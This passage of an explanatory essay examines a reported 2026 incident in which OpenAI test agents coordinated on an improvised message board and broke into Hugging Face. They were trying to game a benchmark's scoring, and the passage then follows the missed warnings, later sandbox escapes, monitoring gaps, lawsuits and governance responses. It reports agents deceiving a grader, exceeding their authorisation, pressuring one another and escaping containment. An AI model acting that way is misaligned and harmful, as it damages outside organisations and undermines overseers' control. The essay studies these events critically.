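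The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Those directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Investors and employees now hold ordinary shares. The profit caps appear to be gone, although some critics pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed the details.

The two attorneys general did not object to the final terms. The conditions Delaware announced kept the foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors, required those directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, and let a foundation committee halt the release of a model. Formally, these are stronger checks than most companies have. Weiss would still ask who is most indispensable to OpenAI, and the answer probably includes the same investors, computing suppliers and senior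 staff as in 2023.

### What the agents did

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. The company uses such tests to find out what its models can do, so it left out some of the safeguards included in the versions it sells.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report that on 8 July OpenAI started experiments with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. That evening, one agent left a request for help where others could find it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were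 communicating on an improvised message board.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity peaked on 11 July. Agents running on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release carried out most of the attack, although some agents ran on the company's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents tried to get passing scores on tasks they could not do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

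Agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without completing the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each code, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, but it also describes the agents as preoccupied with the scoring. The attack could not have helped them, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they obtained the codes.

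Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Others took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would help the others learn something about the scoring. These were instrumental goals of the kind Olds had described to LeCun in 2019. As LeCun and Zador predicted, the agents had no drive for dominance, but they still got into other people's computers.

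Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% joined it, though they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was unethical or outside their task. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then continued after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

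Employees at Wells Fargo had also broken rules they understood, because they feared for their jobs. For the agents, training is the likelier cause. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased during that run. This fits the experiments in which models that learned to exploit tests behaved worse elsewhere, although here it happened in a commercial laboratory and nobody intended it.

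### Who noticed first

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company did not know which model the system used. Hugging Face's own AI tools had flagged the attack and then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days.

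LeCun had proposed that defensive machines could deal with rogue ones, and this is a modest example. But when Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model, on its own computers.

On 19 July, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on the company's network. Staff began stopping the tests, and on 20 July they connected the activity to Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they made the connection when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its responsibility the next day.

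OpenAI could have acted earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining unauthorised internet access. On 4 July, heavy agent activity brought down part of the company's research infrastructure. Security staff repaired it, erasing the agents' messages in the process, and then let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report says that OpenAI missed, and failed to act on, several warnings.

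Weiss argues that a company's managers can harm society either because their interests conflict with the public's or because they lack the competence to see a danger. The missed warnings look mostly like a failure of competence, since the people who had seen the behaviour were in different teams from the people who could have stopped it. A director with no financial stake would probably have known even less about the behaviour.

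The missing safeguards are harder to explain this way. OpenAI had already built programs that read agents' written reasoning and report misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. Leaving off a safeguard that makes a model refuse dangerous requests helps measure what the model can do, but these monitoring programs would not have interfered with that measurement.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that, in later tests, the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT made the agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues did not check these claims. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked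 Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so their inquiry mostly excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

After the attack, OpenAI isolated the research model and delayed some of its training. In August it announced it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, on the models it planned to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks. When OpenAI published its account on 26 August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It said the work had caused significant costs and delays, and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

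The new precautions did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's reasons for restarting on 1 October. Teams of agents had tried to break out of the research environment, found several previously unknown weaknesses and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could easily use without being detected by its monitors.

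Outsiders could not confirm that this was enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood had described weaknesses they found in a separate review. One of these could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

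OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported in late September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This was a clearer sacrifice than the training pauses, because a finished model could have started earning money immediately.

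### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Within weeks, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records, as *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported on 4 August. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that Iowa's attorney general led the group and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

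California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and issued a subpoena on 1 October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) quotes his view that developers have a legal duty to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, both during testing and after release. He sued OpenAI in November (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)).

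The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without adequate oversight, and that it misled the public. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* adds that Bonta considers the attack foreseeable and a breach of California's unfair competition law. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings will help the state argue that the company could have foreseen the danger, but doesn't prove that anyone knew an attack on an outside company was likely.

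Delaware's inquiry relates more directly to OpenAI's structure. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state subpoenaed the company a year after approving its restructuring. Weiss cites other scholars who think attorneys general often supervise nonprofits weakly and with limited resources. The subpoena suggests that Delaware is at least willing to ask questions after a failure.

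### How long the correction took

The correction time depends on which event one counts as the first knowledge of the harm, and on what counts as an effective correction.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security alert, 19 July | Staff begin stopping the tests, 19 July | Less than a day |
| Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | Staff begin stopping the tests, 19 July | 8 days |
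| A team at OpenAI sees forbidden internet access, late May | Staff begin stopping the tests, 19 July | About 8 weeks |
| A team at OpenAI sees forbidden internet access, late May | Training resumes after the second escape, 1 October | About 4 months |

The delay at Wells Fargo began in 2002, when some managers learned of cheating at one branch. By the same standard, OpenAI's delay began in late May, when a team saw the forbidden behaviour, even though the team did not know where it would lead. OpenAI stopped the tests in July, but the escape in September showed that this had not solved the underlying problem. Four months is therefore the fairer figure, and it is a minimum because nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that the repairs work.

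OpenAI took eight weeks, which was fast for a company. Wells Fargo took 14 years, and Facebook took more than a year to remove the points for angry reactions. But OpenAI took almost 20 times as long as its agents, which went from a first request for help to running code on Hugging Face's servers in less than three days.

OpenAI has since tried to respond faster to the most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This standing instruction to stop is an improvement on Facebook's process, in which engineers often needed permission from managers to change the news feed. It works only if the monitoring detects the problem and staff follow the rule even when a pause is expensive.

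### LeCun's reading and Russell's

LeCun could cite the incident as an example of the process he described in 2019, because harm appeared, people studied it, and OpenAI changed both its machines and its procedures. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. No one has reported a death. Other developers can learn from the account OpenAI published of its mistakes, much as aircraft makers learn from crash reports.

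But OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. The activity dropped on 12 and 13 July because many of the agents' runs had ended and their search had found little that would help deceive the scorer, according to Wijk and colleagues. Hugging Face removed the intruders from its systems. The remaining agents then turned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster before OpenAI noticed. The harm stayed limited partly because these agents were trying to raise a test score and found nothing at Hugging Face that improved it.

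LeCun had also compared Russell's worry to a warning about cars without brakes. OpenAI had working safeguards but left them off during a test of how capable its AI was. This supports both LeCun's belief that engineers know how to build safeguards and Mallah's reply that businesses have reasons not to wait until everything is safe.

The important fact for Russell is that agents with a narrow task took harmful steps that nobody had requested. He would have to concede that the test did ask them to break into software, so attacking a real company was closer to their task than attacking a person would be to a coffee robot's. Even so, nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of them recognised this.

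One of OpenAI's remedies resembles Russell's proposal. The company is training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken or impossible, instead of pursuing the score by any means. If an agent gets 1 point for a pass and 0 for stopping, and cheating on an impossible task has a 1% chance of earning a pass, then cheating earns 0.01 points on average and training favours it over stopping. If stopping earned 0.3 points, the agent would do better to stop.

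But an agent with a 20% chance of honestly solving a hard task would also get a higher expected reward by stopping (0.3 instead of 0.2). OpenAI therefore wants to reward stopping only when it is necessary, which requires a grader that can identify impossible tasks. For some ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI did not know whether a solution existed. The reward for stopping is another proxy, but a better one than a reward for passing alone.

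### Whether a company can afford to stop

Russell's other concern was that a company under commercial pressure decides when to stop. After July, OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it could have sold, which is some evidence against him. But it also decided by itself when to end the pauses. Its public account of the pauses describes the work of researchers and security staff but does not mention the foundation or the committee that can halt a release.

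Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also has a structure for protecting the public interest, a trust that can elect a growing share of the company's directors and eventually a majority. Weiss notes that the five trustees have no financial stake in the company, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without their consent. Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

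In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this exception is that if a careful developer stops alone, it will lose ground to less careful ones and the world will be no safer. Trustees who cared only about society might accept that argument for the same reason the directors in Weiss's model release a product without its safety feature.

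The argument is reasonable for one company, but its effect on the industry is troubling. At most one developer can have a significant lead, and in a close race nobody does. If every developer adopted the same exception, none would have to pause when competition was fiercest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

Anthropic still chose to pause some of its work. It announced in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks after its own models broke into outside organisations during tests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do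 the same. Both companies were willing to let outsiders watch them, which would hurt them much less than falling behind a rival.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring programs were not running on the July tests, but under the accord the company would still have decided whether to switch them on.

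The accord also doesn't solve the problem behind Anthropic's exception. A developer that wants to pause needs to know that its rivals will pause too, and a promise they can break without penalty gives it little assurance. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general asked Congress for binding rules on large AI models and their developers. Such rules could apply to every American developer, so a company that paused to repair its safeguards would not have to fear losing customers to a domestic rival that skipped the repairs.
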